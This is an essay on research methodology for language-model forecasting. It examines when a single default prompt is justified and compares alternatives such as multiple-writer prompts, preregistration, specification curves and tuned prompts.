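Kauk used a single prompt for 241 models, and most published forecasts from language models also come from a single prompt. Trying a few others usually takes little extra work, so researchers who use only one should have a reason. There are several good reasons, but they favor different kinds of default, and each supports a narrower claim than people tend to make.

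### Four meanings of "default"

By "default prompt", some researchers mean the plainest wording that gets a usable answer. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave four AI agents a prompt like this. In three sentences, they told each agent to research the question, produce the most accurate probability it could and explain the answer briefly. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which builds research and forecasting agents. Their benchmark has 1,417 questions about the last months of 2025. The agents search a frozen library of web pages saved before the outcomes, so they can't simply look up the answers.

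Others use "default prompt" to mean a benchmark's standard prompt. The Metaculus template is one example. It is elaborate, with a job-interview scenario, four notes and a reminder about the status quo, and it is the default only because every model on the leaderboard gets it.

Researchers can also copy a default prompt's wording from earlier work to compare the answers, as Kauk did with the survey question about extinction.

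Finally, people say a model is running on its defaults when they keep the provider's settings and add no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before the user's message). This setup doesn't specify how to word the question. It also differs from the provider's own chat app, which normally has a system prompt.

An experiment can use a default in one sense and not in another. FutureSearch gave its agents the question in very plain wording, but also a system prompt it had tuned for web research. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to publish every word the model receives.

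### The case for using one

Liptay and colleagues left out forecasting advice to approximate what people get when they ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a standard "pro" plan. That aim is sensible, but real users rarely write like researchers. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions about university matters with students' own, which include "Timetable?" and "Session end date?".

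FutureSearch's questions are at the other extreme. One, about a strike by Nigerian university staff, has about a page of rules, one of which excludes strikes that began before October 15, 2025. The agent first concluded that a strike already under way resolved the question Yes, then noticed that the strike had begun on October 13 and continued its research. Its first conclusion would have been correct if the question had been only "Will Nigerian lecturers strike this fall?"

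FutureSearch needs precise rules to score the forecasts, and its prompt resembles ordinary use mainly in giving no advice. That is a reasonable case for the prompt, but the results then describe how well agents answer carefully specified questions without advice. A claim about typical users needs messages like theirs, which are hard to collect. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found about 1,300 relevant messages on six political topics in public chat logs, and Chalkidis does not treat them as representative of real traffic. Only four were about the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because the logs were too old. This problem is worse for forecasting, since the questions are always about things that haven't happened yet.

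Chalkidis instead had a model write new messages in the style of real ones. Human judges ranked sets of three messages by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The real messages averaged a rank of 1.25 and the generated ones 1.26, while messages made from a template, such as "What is your opinion on X?", averaged 1.53. A model can therefore generate realistic messages, but someone still has to decide which users it should imitate.

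A plain prompt also has few places for a hint at the answer, but plain wording isn't always neutral. When Chalkidis' messages were supposed to express no political stance, the templates made the models' leanings look stronger than the generated messages did. The exaggeration was in the direction of the text that filled the template's blank. A yes-or-no forecasting question can also hint at an answer by naming one of the outcomes, but a longer prompt would contain the same question, so this is no reason to avoid the plain one.

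Another reason to keep the default is that neither the 37 prompt changes that Schoenegger and colleagues tested nor Metaculus' automated search produced a prompt that was reliably more accurate across models. In a newer test, Liptay and colleagues gave their best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, a structured prompt with forecasting tips. Its Brier score was 0.131, the same as with the plain prompt. The benchmark can detect differences of about 0.004, so this result is better evidence than most null results, although the test was not an equivalence test.

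But such comparisons cover only the prompts somebody thought to try. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) makes this objection to ablations in general, which can find only the best of a limited and arbitrarily chosen set. Another of FutureSearch's tests did find a better prompt. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a research summary and could not search, it scored 0.141 with a plain prompt and 0.129 with a structured one. That improvement of 0.012 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.018) is as large as the Claude agent's lead over the second-best agent. The structured prompt had already produced the best forecasts in an earlier study of the same questions, so selection may have slightly inflated the improvement.

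The tips may be more useful to a model that can't look for more evidence. The claim that no alternative is better holds only for some setups, so researchers who find it true for an agent can't assume it is true for a bare model without testing it.

However, a default prompt doesn't have to be the best one to be useful. If a model given a mediocre prompt forecasts better than people, it would presumably also do so with a good prompt. But if it forecasts worse than people with a default prompt, the prompt may be the reason.

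In benchmarks, a fixed prompt is also justified because it makes results comparable across models and dates. Karger and colleagues test a standard set of models on each new set of questions, every two weeks, so that readers can follow performance over time. If the prompt changed along with the models, nobody could tell which had caused an improvement.

Over several years, though, a fixed prompt can become a worse test. A 50-token limit on replies suited models in 2024 that answered at once, but it could cut off a current model that reasons before answering. Replacing the prompt makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, but keeping it measures how well new models handle an outdated format. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by running the old and new versions together for a while. A benchmark can do the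 same with two prompts. It should test several models on both, because the change may help some more than others.

### Choosing the prompt before seeing the results

Finally, a default stops researchers from picking a prompt for its result, provided they commit to it in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of a language-model experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates toward it. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the models' estimates moved strongly away from the number. A researcher could publish any of these findings and even add three models that agree with it as a robustness check.

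Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to preregister their experiments by publishing the exact prompts, models and analysis before collecting data. Some economists object that this is pointless when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can check the result. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to try many versions unnoticed and publish one with a pleasing result. Rerunning the published version would reproduce that result but would not reveal the versions the researcher discarded.

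A harder problem is that researchers can try many prompts first and preregister the best one. Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models they tried during development, but a dishonest researcher can lie. An honest researcher can also be misled, because picking the prompt that seems to work best out of 15 selects partly for luck. A preregistered test on new questions would remove the advantage gained from luck.

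Borrowing a benchmark's prompt gives some of the same protection without extra work, because someone else chose the words without knowing how they would affect the new study. The protection disappears if developers can choose prompts for their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept the default changed the rankings noticeably. A developer may cause this without bad faith, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

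Preregistering a single prompt stops researchers from choosing one after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the choice less arbitrary, as Vaccaro concedes. Researchers can instead preregister a set of prompts and the rule for combining their results.

### Representative of which prompts?

Prompts don't form a ready-made population that a sample can represent, as a country's voters do for an opinion poll. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on grading learners' English with language models, treats defining the population as a substantive decision for the researcher. For example, a version of the prompt that adds a grading criterion is a different test and doesn't belong in the population.

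For forecasting, the population could be all paraphrases of one prompt, the messages people send to chatbots, the prompts in published studies, or the prompts skilled bot builders would write. The same default can be typical of one population and extreme in another. FutureSearch's prompt, which includes a page of rules, would be unusually long for a chatbot message but would contain unusually little advice for a bot builder's prompt.

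*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt (a basic one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that supplies background material) as a sample of commonly used strategies. Because it names this population, readers can argue about whether three is enough and whether the choice was fair. Most studies leave the population unstated, which risks what the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973 called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes this fallacy as a failure to treat particular language materials as a sample. For example, someone who compares memory for 20 nouns and 20 verbs has tested 40 words, and needs to allow for the choice of words before generalizing to all nouns and verbs.

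A simple model helps to separate the ways in which a default can mislead. Ignoring run-to-run noise, write the forecast from one prompt as

forecast = *t* + *b* + *a* + *w*,

where *t* is the best forecast the evidence allows, *b* is an error that all reasonable prompts share, *a* is due to the general approach of the person who wrote the prompt, and *w* is due to the exact wording. As an invented example, suppose that *b* is 6 percentage points, that *a* has a standard deviation of 4 points across writers and that *w* has a standard deviation of 1 point.

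A researcher who makes ten versions by editing the default varies only *w*. The ten forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so their average seems to have a standard error of 0.3. But all ten prompts share one writer's approach, and the average for another writer's prompts could easily be 4 or 5 points away. Forecasts from ten prompts by ten different writers would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which gives their average a more realistic standard error of 1.3.

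*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) provides some evidence that results can depend heavily on who writes the prompt. The study tested whether models give up a correct answer when the user contradicts it, using the researchers' standard contradiction and twelve others that two people had written independently. Results for the twelve differed from those for the standard one by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points. The models were small and the task was factual recall under pressure, so forecasts may well vary less, but the experiment is still worth copying. The writers of the alternative prompts should know the question, the evidence and the answer format, but not see the default.

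Tests like Yang and colleagues' three rewordings on Prophet Arena or the 36 names in *EconEvals* are worth running, but they cover only prompts close to the default.

The variance between prompts can't be estimated from one prompt, and a small set gives a poor estimate even if the prompts are good. In Kishore's worked example, which uses artificial data with four prompts, the 95% interval for this variance runs from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompts and having two experts confirm that they specify the same task.

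### Why the same words may not be a fair test

Even when every model gets the same prompt, that prompt may suit some models better than others. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, now superseded, on seven benchmarks. They compared the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, with several alternatives. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude was slightly ahead, 35.3% to 34.2%.

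The likely explanation is that o3 Mini reasons before it answers whether or not the prompt asks it to, so with the standard prompt, one model reasoned and the other didn't. That is a real difference between the products as people use them, but a hospital can learn little from it about which model could do the calculations better with a suitable prompt.

Aali and colleagues report that giving each model its best prompt changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks, but didn't change the order of the six models by average score across the benchmarks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a similar pattern with 15 models and three prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate. One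 shared prompt therefore seems good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to order models of similar strength reliably.

Some of the apparent unfairness may come from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their sensitivity to the prompt to rigid grading that marked correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. When another model judged the answers, the rankings agreed better across templates. Forecasts don't need a model to judge them, but a program still has to find the number in the reply. If it can't read "3 in 10", a model that often answers that way will look worse than it is.

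### What averages and stable answers leave out

If no single prompt is representative, a researcher can average the forecasts from many, but the average still depends on which prompts the researcher includes, and that choice is less visible than the choice of a single prompt. Suppose a model forecasts 6% when the prompt includes a reminder about the status quo and 12% when it doesn't. The average over twelve prompts is 7.5% if nine of them include the reminder and 10.5% if only three do.

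Averages can still be useful. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt to simulate 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires. The real people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, but their average, 0.21, was close to the true value. For the spread of answers to one of the questionnaires, however, the typical simulation differed from the human data nearly four times as much as one half of the human data differed from the other. Averaging can cancel errors that go in different directions, but it doesn't reduce *b*, the error that all the prompts share.

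Stable answers are no protection against a shared error either. Consistency across repeated runs is the weakest evidence, because it doesn't even rule out an effect of the wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose important genes from a dataset. Two similar prompts each gave nearly the same list every time, but the two lists differed from each other. (The prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so some of this may have been a correct response.)

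In Kishore's artificial data, the simulated models had a built-in preference for long answers, worth 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. Their grades were still very consistent, and averaging them over four prompts and three models produced a correlation of 0.88 with human grades. None of the usual checks detected the preference, which appeared only when the errors were compared directly with the length of the answers.

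In the invented forecasting example, ten prompts from ten writers would still leave a typical error of about 6.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from *b*, so more prompts would hardly help. Liptay and colleagues may have found shared errors like this when they ran the Claude agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. However, the researchers had picked the questions partly because another model had forecast them badly. Some of the 89 outcomes were probably surprises, since an event with a 20% chance sometimes happens. The runs also used only one prompt. To find shared errors, researchers need outcomes for many questions or some other independent check.

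### Reporting the whole spread

A researcher can use a specification curve to report the results of every defensible prompt instead of defending one. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice in the prompt, runs the combinations and plots the results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each result. Social scientists developed the method for data analysis. In one case in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of the same survey data on immigration and welfare. The estimated effect was negative in some analyses and positive in others, and no single choice fully explained the sign.

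Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026). They asked six models to answer three questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, as American voters would. They varied the model, the description of the voter, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. The full grid had 2,592 cells, and they analyzed 600 specifications.

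Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and in 83% on the third. A reader who only wants to know which party's simulated voters favor a policy more can therefore mostly ignore the prompt. Agreement across specifications is much stronger evidence for this difference than a single prompt could provide.

The curve also helps to identify which choices matter. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The most important choice therefore depended on the question, which would not have been clear from testing only one.

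No other choice explained more of the variance than the model did on gun control (0.065), so the separate effects of all six choices add up to at most 48.5% (0.160 + 5 × 0.065) if the choices varied independently. More than half of the variance must then come from combinations of choices or from noise, and changing one choice at a time would have missed much of it.

But the specifications also shared an error. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the gap among real voters in 2024. Finding this error required the survey of real people, because the curve alone could not have revealed it, however many specifications it contained.

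Readers can also easily mistake a specification curve for a probability distribution. If 95% of prompts give a forecast above 10%, it doesn't follow that the true chance is 95% likely to be above 10%. The 95% depends on which prompts the researcher considered defensible, and adding a dozen near-copies of one prompt would change it. Crainic and colleagues propose a reporting standard for prompts, which would at least make such choices visible. To make the curve convincing, researchers should also fix the list of prompts before running any, as Vaccaro recommends.

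A modest version would often be enough for forecasts. A researcher could ask five people to write two prompts each, run all ten on the same questions, and publish each prompt's average forecast and Brier score, with the default marked. Readers could then see whether the default is typical of the prompts these people wrote, and leave out any prompt they distrust.

### Using a prompt tuned on other questions

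The other alternative is to look for the best prompt and report how well the model does with it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends this as standard procedure for choosing a model for an application, because a company that builds a product will tune its prompt anyway. A model that does badly with a default prompt but very well after a few hours of tuning may be the better choice. Tuning changed which models ranked highest in the study, but the study used only two tuning methods and didn't repeat the tuning, so some of the changes may have been due to chance. It also left out reasoning models.

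Tuning must use different questions from the final test. FutureSearch went further and used a different kind of task. It tuned its agent's system prompt, tools and time management on the difficult web research tasks in Deep Research Bench before testing the agent on forecasting, so the prompt could not have been chosen to fit the outcomes of the 1,417 forecasting questions.

But separate questions don't guarantee a fair comparison of models. If FutureSearch tuned its agent mainly with one company's models, those models may have an advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored better than Gemini 3.1 Pro when each ran the agent (0.131 versus 0.143, where lower is better), but worse when both received the same research summaries (0.153 versus 0.141). Liptay and colleagues attribute Claude's better score with the agent to better research, which is plausible, but an agent that happens to suit Claude would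 produce the same pattern.

Tuning can also be less valuable than it appears. In Aali and colleagues' study, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 66.2%. Two automated optimizers, which also chose worked examples, reached about 66.3%. The researchers kept the tuning data separate from the test, so the small additional gain didn't come from tuning on test questions, but it hardly justifies the extra work. Most of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which any default prompt could include.

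The result also depends on the search method. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried six optimizers on eight models, using chess puzzles. The best optimizer differed from model to model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. Most models improved significantly with at least one optimizer, but the study didn't correct for the number of tests. With six independent tests at the 5% level, a model that no optimizer helped would appear to improve about a quarter of the time.

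Which prompt is best also depends on the measure. In Cummins' simulations, setups that ranked people better on one questionnaire tended to be worse at reproducing the relationship between the two questionnaires. Likewise, a forecasting prompt tuned for the Brier score may do badly under a logarithmic score, which penalizes extreme mistakes more. Tuning also requires known outcomes, and there are none for estimates of extinction risk, so any tuning would have to use other questions and assume that the improvement carries over.

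Results from a tuned prompt and a default prompt measure different things. The tuned result is evidence of what a model can do after a certain amount of work on the prompt, so a report should state how many prompts were tried, and every model should get the same tuning budget. Improvements from tuning also may not last. Metaculus' optimized prompt gave GPT-4.1 an advantage in testing that didn't appear in a live tournament.

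### Matching the claim to the evidence

Sometimes a single prompt is the whole population of interest. If a company's product sends the same prompt with every question, its customers get the accuracy measured with that prompt, and other wordings are irrelevant. Kishore draws the same distinction for models. The reliability of grades from a panel of three models is 0.98 if the claim is only about those three, and 0.93 if it is about models in general.

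A default prompt gives the least support to claims about what a model "believes". A person's belief is supposed to survive a change in the wording of the question, so a single answer is very weak evidence of one. If several writers' prompts, the negated question and related questions all gave compatible probabilities, one could reasonably say that the model has a stable disposition to answer in a certain range. Even then, the answers might come from a well-known survey in the training data. It is safer to write "The model answered 10% to this question", which still reports everything the evidence supports.

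How much the spread of forecasts across prompts matters for a decision depends on the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a manufacturer will pay for a second supplier if the chance of an export ban is above 20%. The default prompt gives 26%, but ten prompts from different writers give forecasts between 12% and 31%, four of them below 20%. With only the default forecast, the manufacturer would not see how close the decision is. If the second supplier were cheap enough to be worthwhile at 5%, all ten prompts would lead to the same decision, and the manufacturer would only need to worry about the evidence, since ten prompts that include the same outdated article can all give the same wrong answer.

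In *FinForesight*, about one in six forecasts of market events crossed 50% after a rewording, so close calls like this are probably common.

| Claim | Is a default prompt enough? | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| One model forecasts better than another | Yes, if the claim is limited to that prompt or the gap is large. No for models of similar strength | The full prompt and settings, the paired difference with its interval, and the ranking under prompts from several writers. If anyone tuned a prompt, the tuning budget for each model |
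| A model is this accurate in use | Only if the product or its users send that prompt | Who the users are, results for a sample of their messages or for the complete product, and the share of questions without a usable answer |
| A model "believes" the chance is 10% | No | Forecasts from a stated set of prompts, run-to-run noise, answers to the negated and related questions, and any sign that the model is repeating a published estimate |
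| Someone should act on this forecast | No | The probability at which the decision changes, forecasts from several wordings, the evidence the model saw and its date, and the model's record on similar questions |
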